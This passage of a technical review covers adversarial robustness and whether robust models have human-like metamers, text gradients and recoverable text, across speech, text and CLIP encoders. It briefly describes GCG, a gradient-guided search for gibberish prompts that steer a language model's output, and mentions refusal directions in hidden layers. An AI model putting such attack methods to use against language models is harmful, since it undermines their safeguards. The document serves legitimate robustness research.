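People could have individual invariances too. One person might then fail to recognise another person's metamers, and the networks' failure would not distinguish them from people. Nobody can run the same search on a brain to find out. But Feather and colleagues argue that a recognition system doesn't need these invariances, because changes to training and architecture greatly reduced them in networks.

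### Why robustness doesn't predict recognisable metamers

Across 17 speech networks, the correlation between robustness and metamer recognisability was 0.63, but it came mostly from the gap between adversarially trained networks and the rest. Among the adversarially trained networks, Feather and colleagues saw no obvious relationship, though one would be expected if robustness itself made metamers recognisable.

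The robustness scores for the speech networks came only from attacks on the waveform, which weakens this evidence. These scores may favour networks trained against such attacks, while the networks trained on cochleagram perturbations had the most recognisable metamers. A score that included cochleagram attacks might correlate better with metamer recognisability.

The evidence from image networks is more extensive. In a set of 25 adversarially trained networks that varied widely in robustness, the correlation between robustness and metamer recognition was 0.31 and not statistically significant. With so few networks, the true correlation could be anywhere from zero to about 0.6, which rules out a close relationship but not a moderate one.

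A comparison of two modified versions of the image network AlexNet is more persuasive. LowpassAlexNet reduces aliasing. VOneAlexNet begins with fixed filters modelled on the primate visual cortex, and its training adds noise to their responses. The two were about equally robust, and both were more robust than the standard AlexNet. They were also about equally resistant to an attack that slightly alters one picture so that its activations match those of another. Yet people recognised LowpassAlexNet's metamers much more often, mainly at intermediate stages. Recognition improved little at the final stages.

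A network can be robust but fail the metamer test, or pass the test without being robust, because the two involve different sets of sounds. A robust network gives the same label to a recording and to sounds that people can't tell apart from it. The metamer test uses sounds that the network represents the same way as the recording, and the network passes if people hear the same word in them.

A network can be robust around a recording and still give the same output for sounds that people hear as noise. Suppose that a sound is a single number, and that people hear "yes" if the number is close to 1, "no" if it is close to 0, and noise otherwise. A network that rounds the number and keeps only the last digit outputs 1 for a recording at exactly 1. Any change smaller than 0.5 leaves the output the same, so the network is robust around that recording. But it also outputs 1 for 11, 21 and 31, which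 people hear as noise. Adversarial training with a limit of 0.5 wouldn't reveal this problem, because it doesn't try changes large enough to reach those numbers.

Feather and colleagues conclude that something about adversarial training makes metamers more recognisable, but that robustness itself isn't the cause. They don't identify which aspect of the training is responsible. This matters for any claim that robust models are human-aligned, because a model that is more robust, or made robust by another method, may not have more recognisable metamers.

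### Noise in the model ear

Adding noise inside a network is one such method. In *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) added Gaussian noise to the cochleagram in CochResNet50. The idea comes from biology, where a neuron's response to the same sound varies between presentations. They compared this stochastic network with one trained adversarially on waveform changes of up to 0.001 per sample.

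A moderate amount of noise gave the most robustness, and the stochastic network was only slightly less accurate under attack than the adversarially trained one. Noise can make a network look robust when it only obscures the gradient that the attacker needs, so Dapello and colleagues averaged eight noisy gradients at each step of the attack. With the noise turned off after training, the network was still much more robust than the standard one, so the noise had changed what the network learned. Leaving the noise on gave some further protection.

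To find out how the networks achieve this, Dapello and colleagues made 50 slightly perturbed copies of each of 100 clips. The activations that the copies of one clip produce at a given layer form a cloud. They measured its width as

$$R_M\sqrt{D_M}$$

where $R_M$ is the cloud's radius and $D_M$ the number of dimensions over which it spreads. A cloud with a radius of 0.2 has a width of 1 if it spreads over 25 dimensions, and 2 if it spreads over 100. They also estimated the capacity of each layer, which is the largest number of clouds that a linear classifier could separate, divided by the number of features. Wide clouds lower the capacity because they are more likely to overlap.

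In the adversarially trained image network, the clouds kept a fairly stable width from layer to layer, while in the standard network they grew wider. With its noise off, the stochastic speech network had a geometry much like that of the adversarially trained speech network. With the noise on, its late layers had a much lower capacity for separating the clouds.

Its robustness under noise arises differently, because the noise spreads the responses to an unaltered clip into a cloud that already covers the places where a small perturbation would move them. The smaller the perturbation, the harder it was for a linear classifier to tell perturbed responses from clean ones. The capacity for perturbed clips therefore stayed about the same as for clean clips from the noisy cochleagram onwards. In the adversarially trained network, this kind of invariance appeared only at the final pooling layer.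 Too much noise also makes the clouds for different words overlap, which lowers accuracy on ordinary speech.

Dapello and colleagues suggest that the noise leads to a more human-like representation. Their evidence is that the network makes fewer mistakes on perturbed clips, but they ran no listening test. They also acknowledge that attacks of this type are often audible. A listener may still hear the same word in a perturbed clip, but this needs checking.

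The results of Feather and colleagues are a reason for caution about the stochastic speech network of Dapello and colleagues. VOneAlexNet also gets some of its robustness from noise, and its metamers were much harder to recognise than LowpassAlexNet's. Feather and colleagues' random controls for speech don't show whether the stochastic speech network has the same problem, because Dapello and colleagues used fresh noise throughout training and chose its level for the best robustness. To find out, one would have to make metamers of that network and play them to people.

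### Larger speech models

CochCNN9 and CochResNet50 are small networks that recognise single words. No published listening test seems to have used metamers of large speech models such as Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, or wav2vec 2.0, which learns from unlabelled recordings. The image networks trained without labels had unrecognisable late-stage metamers, so self-supervised training alone probably wouldn't make the metamers of speech models recognisable.

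Researchers have also compared large speech models with people using brain recordings. *Mapping Whisper Representations to Human ECoG Responses with Interpretable Time-Resolved Neural Encoding* (2026) used electrodes on the surface of the brain and found that Whisper's intermediate layers best matched the brain's responses to speech. The paper takes this as evidence of alignment with human speech perception.

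But networks that predict brain responses well don't necessarily produce recognisable metamers. Feather and colleagues used their speech networks to predict brain scans of people listening to 165 natural sounds. Across 17 networks, the accuracy of the predictions for the whole auditory cortex had almost no correlation with how recognisable the metamers were (−0.06). In the areas most responsive to speech, the correlation was 0.58, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests, though a test with 17 networks could easily miss a real relationship.

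Speech recognisers can also resemble people closely on distorted speech. Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel (2022), in *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition*, tested convolutional, recurrent and transformer systems on distortions from classic listening experiments. One distortion divides speech into short segments and reverses each one. People understand the result perfectly when the segments last between 5 and 50 milliseconds, and partly when they last over 100. The systems' accuracy followed much the same pattern. Speeding up or slowing down the speech also affected the systems and people similarly. The systems matched people less consistently when silence or noise replaced parts of the recording, and in one set of conditions none of them recovered where people do.

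These systems had no adversarial training, so human-like tolerance of distortion doesn't depend on it. The distorted stimuli also start as real speech, while a metamer search starts from noise and can produce sounds far from anything a person would say. Feather and colleagues likewise note that models in their field often agree with people on natural or nearly natural stimuli, and that the differences appear with signals derived from the model itself.

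Most later metamer work concerns images. *MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2026) partly gets around the difficulty of searching for a human brain's metamers. It starts with a natural image, changes it in directions defined by an adversarially trained network, and uses each person's answers to find where the change becomes noticeable. An audio version could show how much listeners differ in the changes they don't notice.

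### Readable gradients for sound

The original observation about image classifiers still has no direct counterpart in sound. Researchers could play a waveform's input gradient to listeners and ask whether it relates to the word whose score it raises, but no such study seems to exist. In the closest result, Feather and colleagues displayed metamers as cochleagrams, and those of robust speech networks looked less like noise.

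Most work on adversarial training for sound has other aims. *Adversarially Training for Audio Classifiers* (2020) trained six architectures on picture-like representations of sound and examined the effect on accuracy and robustness. *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025) works in the other direction, using knowledge of human hearing to train a model of how similar two pieces of music sound, then using that model to defend music classifiers against attacks. Compared with people's forced-choice judgements, the model was fairly good at separating noticeable from imperceptible changes, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 81.2%. Such a model could help restrict a threat model for sound to changes people don't hear, which limits on the waveform don't do.

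## What an input gradient can mean for text

The gradient of a text can't be read directly as text, whereas the gradient of a picture can be displayed as a picture and the gradient of a recording could be played as sound. A text model first replaces each word or word fragment (a token) with a vector, and the gradient describes a change to that vector. The changed vector usually doesn't match any token. Reading the gradient therefore requires a rule for turning it back into words, and different rules can give different words.

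### A vocabulary of three words

Suppose that a model rates reviews of the form "The film was ___", and that only three words can fill the gap. Their vectors are (1, 0) for "fine", (2, 0) for "superb" and (1, 2) for "Tuesday". For a word at $(x, y)$, the model's score for a positive review is

$$s(x,y) = x^2 + 2y - y^2$$

The gradient is $(2x,\ 2-2y)$, which equals (2, 2) at "fine". Adding a tenth of the gradient gives (1.2, 0.2). No word lies at that point, and the nearest one is still "fine".

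Instead of taking that step, one can use the gradient to compare real words. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, did this to find the most damaging edits to a text. If word $b$ replaces word $a$, and their vectors are $e_b$ and $e_a$, the score changes by roughly

$$s(e_b) - s(e_a) \approx (e_b - e_a)\cdot\nabla s(e_a)$$

Ebrahimi and colleagues write this estimate using one-hot vectors, which have one entry for every item in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the item present and 0 everywhere else. The gradient then has a number for each possible word, and the estimate is the new word's number minus the old word's. They use the loss instead of the score because an attacker wants errors. One forward and one backward pass give the estimates for every swap at every position. Computing the exact changes for a text of 20 words with a vocabulary of 50,000 would take about a million forward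 passes.

In the example, the estimate for "superb" is (1, 0) · (2, 2) = 2, and the estimate for "Tuesday" is (0, 2) · (2, 2) = 4. "Tuesday" ranks first, though it has nothing to do with the quality of a film and leaves the actual score at 1, while "superb" raises it from 1 to 4. Both words lie at the same angle to the gradient, so "Tuesday" ranks higher only because it is twice as far away. The estimate grows in proportion to distance but is reliable only over short distances.

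The ranking can also be correct. A model with the score $x^2 + 2y$ has the same gradient at "fine", and in that model "Tuesday" does raise the score by 4. So the gradient at "fine" can't show whether "Tuesday" would fool a model.

### Same answers, different gradients

A second model, with the score $3x - 2$, gives all three words the same scores as the original model, so nobody could tell the two apart by showing them reviews. But its gradient is (3, 0), and the estimates from that gradient are exactly right.

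| | "superb" | "Tuesday" |
|---|---|---|
| Actual change from "fine", both models | 3 | 0 |
| Estimate with $x^2 + 2y - y^2$ | 2 | 4 |
| Estimate with $3x - 2$ | 3 | 0 |

This could hardly happen with images. Pixel values typically come in steps of 1/255, so every image has very close neighbours that are also images, and a reasonably smooth model's scores on those neighbours nearly determine its gradient. With text, a model's scores on real inputs barely constrain the gradient at a word vector.

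Embedding-space adversarial training constrains the score between words, but it doesn't reliably favour the more useful gradient. As a penalty on the gradient's length, it would penalise $3x - 2$ less on average over the three words (a length of 3 against about 3.4), but at "fine" it would penalise the misleading gradient less (2.8 against 3).

*Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs* (Gabrielli, Sestito and Masi, 2025) gives other reasons why the image definition doesn't carry over to language models. An image contains the information about its class, but a single token, like a single pixel, means little on its own. Also, because a language model predicts the next token, every token in its vocabulary is a class, and checking the gradient for each one would take far too much computation.

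### Small edits that change the meaning

Limiting the size of an image perturbation is enough to keep it from changing what a person sees. A change of 8/255 per pixel, for example, is too small to do so in any direction. Limiting the number of edited words in a text doesn't ensure that its meaning stays the same, since "The film was good" and "The film was bad" differ by one word.

Character edits come closest to being harmless. Ebrahimi and colleagues altered characters in news texts to fool a classifier that sorts them into four topics. They allowed an edit only if the result wasn't a word in the vocabulary. At least three online workers sorted each of 600 texts, half of them altered. The workers' median accuracy was 87.5% on the originals and 85.7% on the altered texts. If edits are allowed to produce other vocabulary words, changing even one character can change the meaning, as when "ships"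 becomes "hips". Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) use a similar rule in *Robustness in Both Domains* when they train CLIP's text encoder against single-character edits. They avoid word swaps because these often change the meaning.

Strict conditions on word swaps leave an attacker with few options. Ebrahimi and colleagues required each replacement word to have a similar vector to the original word and the same part of speech, and they excluded common function words. They then fooled a sentiment classifier on only 41 sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly. Other attacks succeed far more often, but under looser conditions.

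In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed 378 people short film and business reviews, including some altered by nine word-level attacks. Each altered review had fooled a classifier. People gave 88.8% of the original reviews the label in the dataset, but only 71.9% of the altered ones. For four of the attacks, people's accuracy was not significantly lower than on the originals, but for two others, BAE and CLARE, it was 55.4%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

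An altered review can keep its label but lose much of its meaning. People who saw the original and altered texts together rated how well the altered text preserved the meaning, from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes"). The average rating was 2.11, and the highest-rated attack scored 2.67. People also suspected that a computer had altered 60% of the attacked texts, compared with 21% of the originals.

The number of altered words had no significant correlation with whether people gave a review its original label, although changing fewer words did help preserve its meaning. The equivalent for images would be finding that a smaller $\varepsilon$ doesn't make a perturbed dog any more likely to still look like a dog.

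Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022) found an even larger effect in a small check of their own attack, TextGrad. TextGrad follows gradients over replacement probabilities to choose which words to replace and with what. It draws candidates from a language model and uses a dictionary to exclude antonyms. Four annotators read 100 successfully attacked film reviews and agreed with the original label only 43.5% of the time. For a version of BAE on the same reviews, they agreed 39.75% of the time. Both figures are below the 50% expected from guessing, so the edits reversed the apparent sentiment more often than they preserved it. Hou and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary and report no figure for the same annotators on unaltered reviews.

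If an edit turns a positive review into a negative one, a classifier should change its answer. Adversarial training that keeps the original label teaches the classifier to ignore a difference that people notice, which makes it less human-aligned. When Hou and colleagues trained a classifier on TextGrad's edits, its accuracy under that attack rose from 6% to 51%, but its accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 93% to 80%. Training on edits from TextFooler, an attack that preserved the label for 86% of the texts in Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey, lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews less, from 93% to 88%. Wrong labels may explain part of the difference, but two attacks are too few to establish this.

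### Perturbations restricted to word directions

Embedding-space adversarial training moves word vectors without asking where they end up. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, tried to make these moves readable by allowing only directions that lead towards real words. For a word with vector $e$, the perturbation is

$$r = \sum_k \alpha_k d_k, \qquad d_k = \frac{e_k - e}{\lVert e_k - e\rVert}$$

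Here $k$ runs over nearby words, ten in their implementation. Each weight $\alpha_k$ is proportional to $d_k \cdot \nabla_e L$, the rate at which the loss rises in the direction of word $k$. Because every $d_k$ has length 1, distance alone no longer gives a word a high weight. If the score replaced the loss, the directions to "superb" and "Tuesday" in the example would get equal weights. If the method allowed only the nearest word, "superb" would be the only option.

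Sato and colleagues interpret each perturbation by reporting the word with the largest weight. In a positive review, their method moved "better" towards "worse". In a sentence with a grammatical error, it moved "practise" towards "play", the right correction. For comparison, they showed perturbations from the earlier, unrestricted form of embedding-space adversarial training, using the word whose direction was closest to each perturbation. These made no sense. For example, one moved the end-of-text marker towards "Analyze".

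The move from "better" to "worse" resembles the gradient of a robust image classifier, which shows a person what would make the picture belong to another class. But much of this readability comes from Sato and colleagues' method, which restricts the perturbation to nearby words. The ten nearest words to "better" probably include several that fit the sentence, so the perturbation will often look sensible whichever model produced it. Fort and Whitaker's multi-resolution search raised the same problem for images, since it produced recognisable pictures even with standard CLIP. A fair comparison would apply the restriction to both a standard and an adversarially trained classifier and ask people which one's word directions make more sense. Sato and colleagues show selected examples, without a standard classifier for comparison or a study with readers.

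Restricting the perturbations didn't make the classifiers less accurate. On film reviews from IMDB, the error rate was 7.05% without adversarial training, 6.12% with unrestricted perturbations and 6.08% with restricted ones. Lowering the error rate was the main purpose of such training at the time. Sato and colleagues didn't measure how well the classifiers resist attacks, so their results aren't evidence that readable perturbations are linked to robustness.

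Barham and Feizi (2019), in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, point out two weaknesses of this method. The weights can be negative, so a perturbation can move away from a word as well as towards it. A mixture of many directions also doesn't correspond to any single word swap. Their own method projects each perturbation onto the direction of whichever of the 15 nearest words is closest in angle. It then keeps only the largest quarter of the perturbations and leaves the other words unchanged.

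They measured the result with perplexity, which is higher the less probable a text is under a language model.

| Perturbation | Perplexity | Increase over the original reviews | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 122.5 | 4.6 | 93.58% |
| Mixture of word directions | 123.9 | 5.9 | 93.58% |
| One word direction, a quarter of the words | 119.0 | 1.1 | 93.54% |

Restricting perturbations to a mixture of word directions gives less probable sequences than not restricting them, so perturbations can point towards real words without producing realistic text. The low figure for Barham and Feizi's method may be largely because it leaves three quarters of the words unchanged. After replacing each perturbed word with the one it had moved towards, they also judged by eye that their method's sequences were more grammatical.

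Those replacements exaggerate how much the classifier's input changed. Barham and Feizi note that with all three methods, the perturbed vectors usually still lie closer to the original word than to any other. If the vector for "better" moves slightly towards "worse", it matches neither word, so there is no fact about whether a reader would still call the review positive.

### Five candidates

Researchers could look for the counterpart of a readable gradient in at least five places.

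| Candidate | What a person would judge | Have researchers compared robust and standard models? |
|---|---|---|
| Word attributions | Whether the highlighted words are the ones that matter | Yes |
| Ranked substitutions | Whether the top swaps make the text a better example of the class | Apparently not |
| Text recovered by inversion | Whether the recovered text means the same as the original | Yes, with automatic scores |
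| Probability ratios between neighbouring texts | Whether the favoured edits are both plausible and typical of the class | Apparently not |
| Directions in hidden layers | Whether moving along the direction changes the output in a recognisable way | Yes, for refusal in language models |

Word attributions are the easiest to obtain. One common version takes the length of the gradient at each word, and another takes the dot product of the gradient and the word's vector. For "fine" in the example, these give 2.8 and 2. Either number can show that the model's answer depends on "fine", but neither shows what change would make the review more positive. Attributions are therefore comparable to an image gradient that highlights the bird in a photograph, but not to the dog that appears when someone follows a gradient. They discard the gradient's direction, which is the part that made people think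 of human-like features in images.

Ranked substitutions keep the gradient's direction. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) explains that HotFlip's swaps and gradient-based attributions use the same gradient, but a swap also specifies the replacement. A reader could look at a classifier's ten best swaps for "fine" and judge whether they make the review more positive. One could avoid errors like the one with "Tuesday" by using the estimate to shortlist swaps and then computing the exact change for each.

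Any comparison would have to specify what the robust model is robust to. Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a news classifier by editing characters. The attack succeeded on 98% of texts after standard training, 87% after training on perturbed character vectors and 69% after training on real edits. Hou and colleagues trained a classifier on perturbed word vectors, and it kept 10% accuracy under the TextGrad attack, compared with 6% for the standard classifier. Robustness to perturbed vectors therefore gives limited protection against edits to the text, and models trained on perturbed vectors might rank swaps quite differently from models trained on real edits.

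#### Recovering text

Inversion avoids the problem of reading a single gradient, because the search takes many steps and ends in real tokens that a reader can compare with the original text. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that inversion recovers more of a caption's words from robust CLIP text encoders than from standard ones. As with image synthesis, however, the result depends on both the model and the search method, so a better search could narrow the gap between the two kinds of encoder.

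Gabrielli and colleagues try to read the gradient more directly. They take the gradient of a language model's loss at one position and pass it through the model's output layer, which normally turns the last hidden state into next-token probabilities. This ranks tokens for that position. They then add a term to the training loss that rewards the model when the correct input token ranks first.

The experiments used a small transformer with three hidden layers, trained on simple stories with a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens. Some versions had to recover every input token, and others only hidden tokens or the first one. Some decoded the gradient alone, while others subtracted it from the word vector and decoded the result. In the test, a search used the decoded gradients to rebuild a story's missing opening from its continuation.

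Gabrielli and colleagues also attacked the models with GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which uses gradients to search for a nonsensical opening that makes a given continuation likely. Such openings exist for ordinary language models too. In SmolLM-360M, one made the continuation "the University of California" more likely than the real opening did. This supports Salvatore and colleagues' suspicion that language models accept a lot of gibberish.

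| Training | Overlap with the true opening (F1) | Success rate of GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.7% | 95.9% |
| Recover every token, gradient subtracted from the word vector | 21.2% | 82.8% |
| Recover every token, gradient alone | 0.7% | 88.1% |
| Recover hidden tokens, gradient alone | 2.8% | 0.8% |

The F1 score combines the share of the true tokens that the search found with the share of the tokens it returned that were true. The three versions not shown had scores between 0.1% and 12.6%, and GCG succeeded on 85% to 89% of attempts against them.

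These results don't show the link found in images. The search recovered barely more from the best version's gradients than from the standard model's, and almost nothing from those of the version that resisted GCG almost completely. GCG also depends on gradients, so that version may simply be hard to search. Gabrielli and colleagues repeated the training and got the same result, but say that it needs more investigation.

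The one version that did slightly better than the standard model may have had too easy a task. It subtracts the gradient from the word's own vector, and this model's output layer uses the same table of vectors as its input. The word's vector alone is therefore strong evidence of which word it is, so training may have created little pressure to put information into the gradient.

The openings that GCG found are a closer match for image synthesis, because each is the result of a gradient-guided search. Among successful attacks, their average perplexity under a separate language model was about 17,300 for the standard model and between 8,300 and 12,300 for the trained models, compared with about 44 for real openings. The search therefore produced somewhat less improbable text with the trained models, but it was still gibberish. No people judged any of the recovered text.

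#### Probability ratios

Srinivas and colleagues compared an image classifier's gradient with the score of the data, a gradient from a diffusion model that shows how to make a picture more probable. Text has no such gradient, but the ratio between the probabilities of two neighbouring texts can take its place. Some discrete diffusion models, which generate text by replacing tokens step by step, learn such ratios.

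Let $x'$ be the text $x$ with one word replaced, and let $y$ be a class. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{p(x'\mid y)}{p(x\mid y)} = \frac{p(y\mid x')}{p(y\mid x)} \cdot \frac{p(x')}{p(x)}$$

The first factor on the right comes from the classifier, and the second from a model of text. Suppose that a classifier gives "The film was fine" a probability of 0.6 of being positive, "The film was superb" 0.9 and "The film was Tuesday" 0.96. Relative to "fine", "Tuesday" scores higher than "superb" on the classifier alone, with a ratio of 1.6 against 1.5. If "superb" is half as common as "fine" in that sentence and "Tuesday" a thousandth as common, the products are 0.75 for "superb" and 0.0016 for "Tuesday".

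This definition uses only real texts, so the arbitrary slope between words doesn't matter. But the second factor can hide the classifier's mistakes. To test whether adversarial training made a classifier more human-aligned, one would compare the first factor across models and use the second only to separate plausible from implausible edits.

The ratios also describe the data, not what people mean. If most reviews that mention a certain director are positive, inserting that director's name makes a review more typical of positive reviews, but a reader wouldn't call it more favourable. Srinivas and colleagues' account of images has the same limitation.

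#### Directions in hidden layers

A direction in a hidden layer can represent something broader than a word, such as the difference between requests a model refuses and requests it answers. Nobody can read the direction itself, so a person would judge the text the model writes with the direction added to its activations. Researchers have used such directions to study how latent adversarial training affects refusal.

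Gabrielli and colleagues also ran a small experiment that resembles the work of Ganz and colleagues on images. They froze DistilBERT, a small text encoder, and trained a classifier on its hidden state to identify both the language and the star rating of product reviews. An extra loss term encouraged the gradient for each class to point towards the hidden state of a random review from that class. The resulting classifier was more accurate than the baseline under every attack they tried, scoring 25.7% against the baseline's 8.9% under the most damaging one. This suggests that aligning gradients can improve robustness in a text model's hidden layer. But the gradients were aligned with hidden states, and the experiment doesn't show that a person could recognise anything in the gradients or the hidden states.

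### Is there a real counterpart?

The case against calling a text gradient human-like begins with the two models that gave every review the same score but had different gradients. If a gradient can change while the model's response to every text stays the same, the gradient doesn't describe how the model treats texts, and it makes little sense to ask whether it is human-like. Any method of translating the gradient into words also affects the result. After a small step from "fine", the nearest word is still "fine", while the HotFlip estimate picks "Tuesday" and comparing angles alone gives a tie. An image gradient only needs rescaling to be displayed, and rescaling doesn't determine whether it resembles a dog. In the one attempt to train a language model to have readable gradients, readability and robustness did not go together.

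One can argue that text has a counterpart to the image gradient, because the most important evidence for images was that changes that raised the model's score for a class also made people more likely to see that class. The gradient itself was less important. Tsipras and colleagues got their most striking pictures by following it for many steps, and Gaziv and colleagues showed people the altered photographs, not the gradients. Text can be changed in the same sense, though by whole words instead of small steps, and one can compute the exact effect of each change on the model's score.

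The disagreement is therefore partly about what the text counterpart must preserve. The case against it is strong, at least for word vectors, if it must be a local direction that people can read. But if it only has to show whether a model and a person respond to changes in the same way, ranked substitutions with exact score changes are a reasonable counterpart, and the closest of the five to the original observation.

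A direct test would give a standard and an adversarially trained classifier the same reviews and the same possible word swaps. People would see two swaps at a time and choose the one that makes the review more positive, and researchers would count how often each classifier ranked the two the same way. Testing only single swaps would miss some interactions between words, since "bad" has a different effect after "not". The swaps should also include odd replacements such as "Tuesday", because a standard classifier may already rank common adjectives much as people do, and in images and sound the largest differences between networks and people appeared on inputs that nobody would normally produce.

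## Recovering text from the embeddings of robust text encoders

Abad Rocamora and colleagues recovered more of a caption's words from the embeddings of robust CLIP text encoders than from those of standard ones. Their inversion test is the text experiment closest to image synthesis, but its result is harder to interpret.

### Training against typos

The training method is called LEAF (Levenshtein Efficient Adversarial Finetuning), and its loss adapts FARE to text. For a caption $S$, it is

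$$L(S) = \max_{S':\; d(S,S')\le k} \lVert g(S') - g_0(S)\rVert_2^2$$

Here $g$ is the text encoder during training and $g_0$ is the original one. The distance $d$ is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn $S$ into $S'$, and $k$ is 1 in the main experiments. As with FARE, the loss would be zero from the start without caption edits, so the original encoder serves as a control.

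A 50-character caption can be edited in 101 places, counting each character, each gap between characters and both ends. With an alphabet of 100 characters, trying every edit would take about 10,000 runs of the encoder. LEAF needs only 100. It picks 50 places at random, tries a space in each, and keeps the place where the space moves the embedding furthest from the original. It then tries 50 random characters in that place and keeps the most damaging one. In a trial on a smaller encoder, training with this search gave almost the same robustness as training with Charmer, a more thorough attack, and took about 3 seconds per batch instead of 118.

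LEAF forbids edits that create new English words. Its implementation is stricter and requires each edit to reduce the number of English words in the caption, so an edit can turn "sign" into "gign" but not "cat" into "car". Without the rule, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 74.7% to 65.5% and the embeddings of different class captions moved closer together, presumably because the encoder had learned to ignore differences between real words. With the rule, accuracy fell only to 72.6%.

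Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured robustness on AG-News, a set of news texts on four topics. CLIP classifies each text by comparing it with one picture per topic. When an attacker could change one character, LEAF raised accuracy from 44.5% to about 63%, while accuracy on unaltered texts barely changed. But training on a single random edit per caption, with no search for a damaging one, raised accuracy under attack by 9.9 points, compared with LEAF's 18.7. The inversion test didn't include an encoder trained that way, so we can't tell from it whether the edits had to be adversarial.

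### Rebuilding captions

Abad Rocamora and colleagues inverted the embeddings with a search method that Wen, Goldblum and colleagues (2023) developed in *Hard Prompts Made Easy* to find prompts for image generators. The search keeps a continuous vector for each position in the text. At each step, it finds the real token nearest to each vector, computes the gradient at those tokens, and uses it to update the continuous vectors. Small updates can therefore add up until a different token becomes the nearest.

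In the example of the three-word vocabulary for film reviews, the score $x^2 + 2y - y^2$ has gradient (2, 2) at "fine". Each step adds a tenth of this gradient, so the vector moves from (1, 0) to (1.2, 0.2), then (1.4, 0.4), then (1.6, 0.6). The first two points are still nearest to "fine", but the third is nearest to "superb", so the search continues with the gradient at "superb".

For each of 100 COCO captions, Abad Rocamora and colleagues started from random tokens and searched for 3,000 steps to find a text whose embedding matched the caption's. Word recall is the share of the caption's words that appear anywhere in the resulting text. BLEU, which ranges from 0 to 100, is also higher when words appear in the same sequence as in the caption.

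| Encoder | Similarity reached, standard → robust | Word recall | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 0.89 → 0.95 | 34.4% → 46.4% | 8.3 → 12.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | 0.86 → 0.93 | 33.5% → 49.0% | 8.9 → 13.7 |
| ViT-g/14 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 43.7% → 54.8% | 5.6 → 12.2 |

The robust encoders did better on every measure at all three sizes. For the caption "A cat in between two cars in a parking lot", the search with the robust ViT-g/14 returned "cat sits in an parking lot between two cars either". With the standard encoder, the result began "cat sitting through parked parking lot" and ended with "alongside two two cars".

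This contrast is much smaller than in images, where the same kind of comparison gave a recognisable picture for the robust model and noise for the standard one. A reader can also guess the subject of many captions recovered from the standard text encoders. This may be partly because the text search can only return real tokens, which rules out most equivalents of pixel noise. Wen and colleagues had already found that their method produced a mix of informative words and gibberish with standard CLIP.

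Word recall also gives credit for words that tell a reader little. For "Two women waiting at a bench next to a street", the standard ViT-H/14 gave "two women waiting bench against street". The robust version recovered only one more word of the caption, "at". Conversely, a synonym counts as a miss. Nobody asked people to judge the recovered texts, so it is unclear how much of the improvement readers would notice.

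### Whether the search was just easier

In Croce and colleagues' image experiments, the noisy images from standard CLIP matched their targets almost perfectly. With standard text encoders, however, the search stopped at average similarities between 0.86 and 0.94, although the original caption would have scored 1. The poor recall could therefore mean that the search failed to find the best match, rather than that the encoder gives gibberish and the caption the same embedding.

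A comparison across sizes gives this explanation some support. The standard ViT-g/14 and the robust ViT-L/14 reached nearly the same similarity (0.94 and 0.95) and had close word recall (43.7% and 46.4%). But their BLEU scores were far apart, and the two encoders differ in size and original training. Similarities from different encoders also may not be comparable, since training an encoder to ignore typos could make its text embeddings more similar in general.

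Standard embeddings contain more than this search recovers. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) trained a language model to reconstruct captions from their embeddings in *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*. It reproduced 28.5% of short test captions exactly from standard ViT-L/14 embeddings. These captions were simpler than many in COCO, and a trained decoder can use its knowledge of English to fill gaps. Still, the result resembles Fort and Whitaker's finding that a better search recovered recognisable images from standard CLIP.

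An easier search would still be an interesting effect of adversarial training, because it would mean that gradients at real words point more reliably towards the right words. This is close to what people mean by a readable gradient in images. But an encoder could have such gradients because it is smoother, without relying on more human-like features. To separate the two explanations, researchers could search longer with the standard encoder until its recovered texts match the caption's embedding about as closely as the robust encoder's do, then ask people which texts preserve the caption's meaning.

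### Word order

BLEU stays below 14 even for the robust encoders, so most of the caption's word order is lost. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest this reflects a known weakness of CLIP. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) gave CLIP pictures that each had two captions, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". CLIP chose the correct caption for 61% of verbs and 56% of spatial relations, where guessing would give 50%.

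They trace the problem to CLIP's training task of matching pictures with captions. Most models they tested found the right picture almost as often when every caption's words were shuffled. If only one picture in a batch shows a horse and grass, the encoder can match it to its caption without representing which is eating the other. Adding captions with swapped words as wrong answers during training made CLIP more sensitive to word order.

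Some of the loss occurs in the text encoder. Across the image-text models that Kamath and colleagues tested, the decoder recovered 34% of captions exactly when word order mattered little ("a cat and a dog") and 15.8% when it mattered more. But some of the information remains. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) trained simple linear classifiers on CLIP's text embeddings to identify, for example, the colour of the cube in "blue cylinder and red cube". The classifiers were right almost every time, compared with 12% for guessing among eight colours. They still reached 85% accuracy on an encoder trained to ignore which attribute belongs to which object, so the test exaggerates how well CLIP represents these pairings. Koishigarina and colleagues conclude that CLIP encodes the pairings but doesn't use them properly when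 matching text with images.

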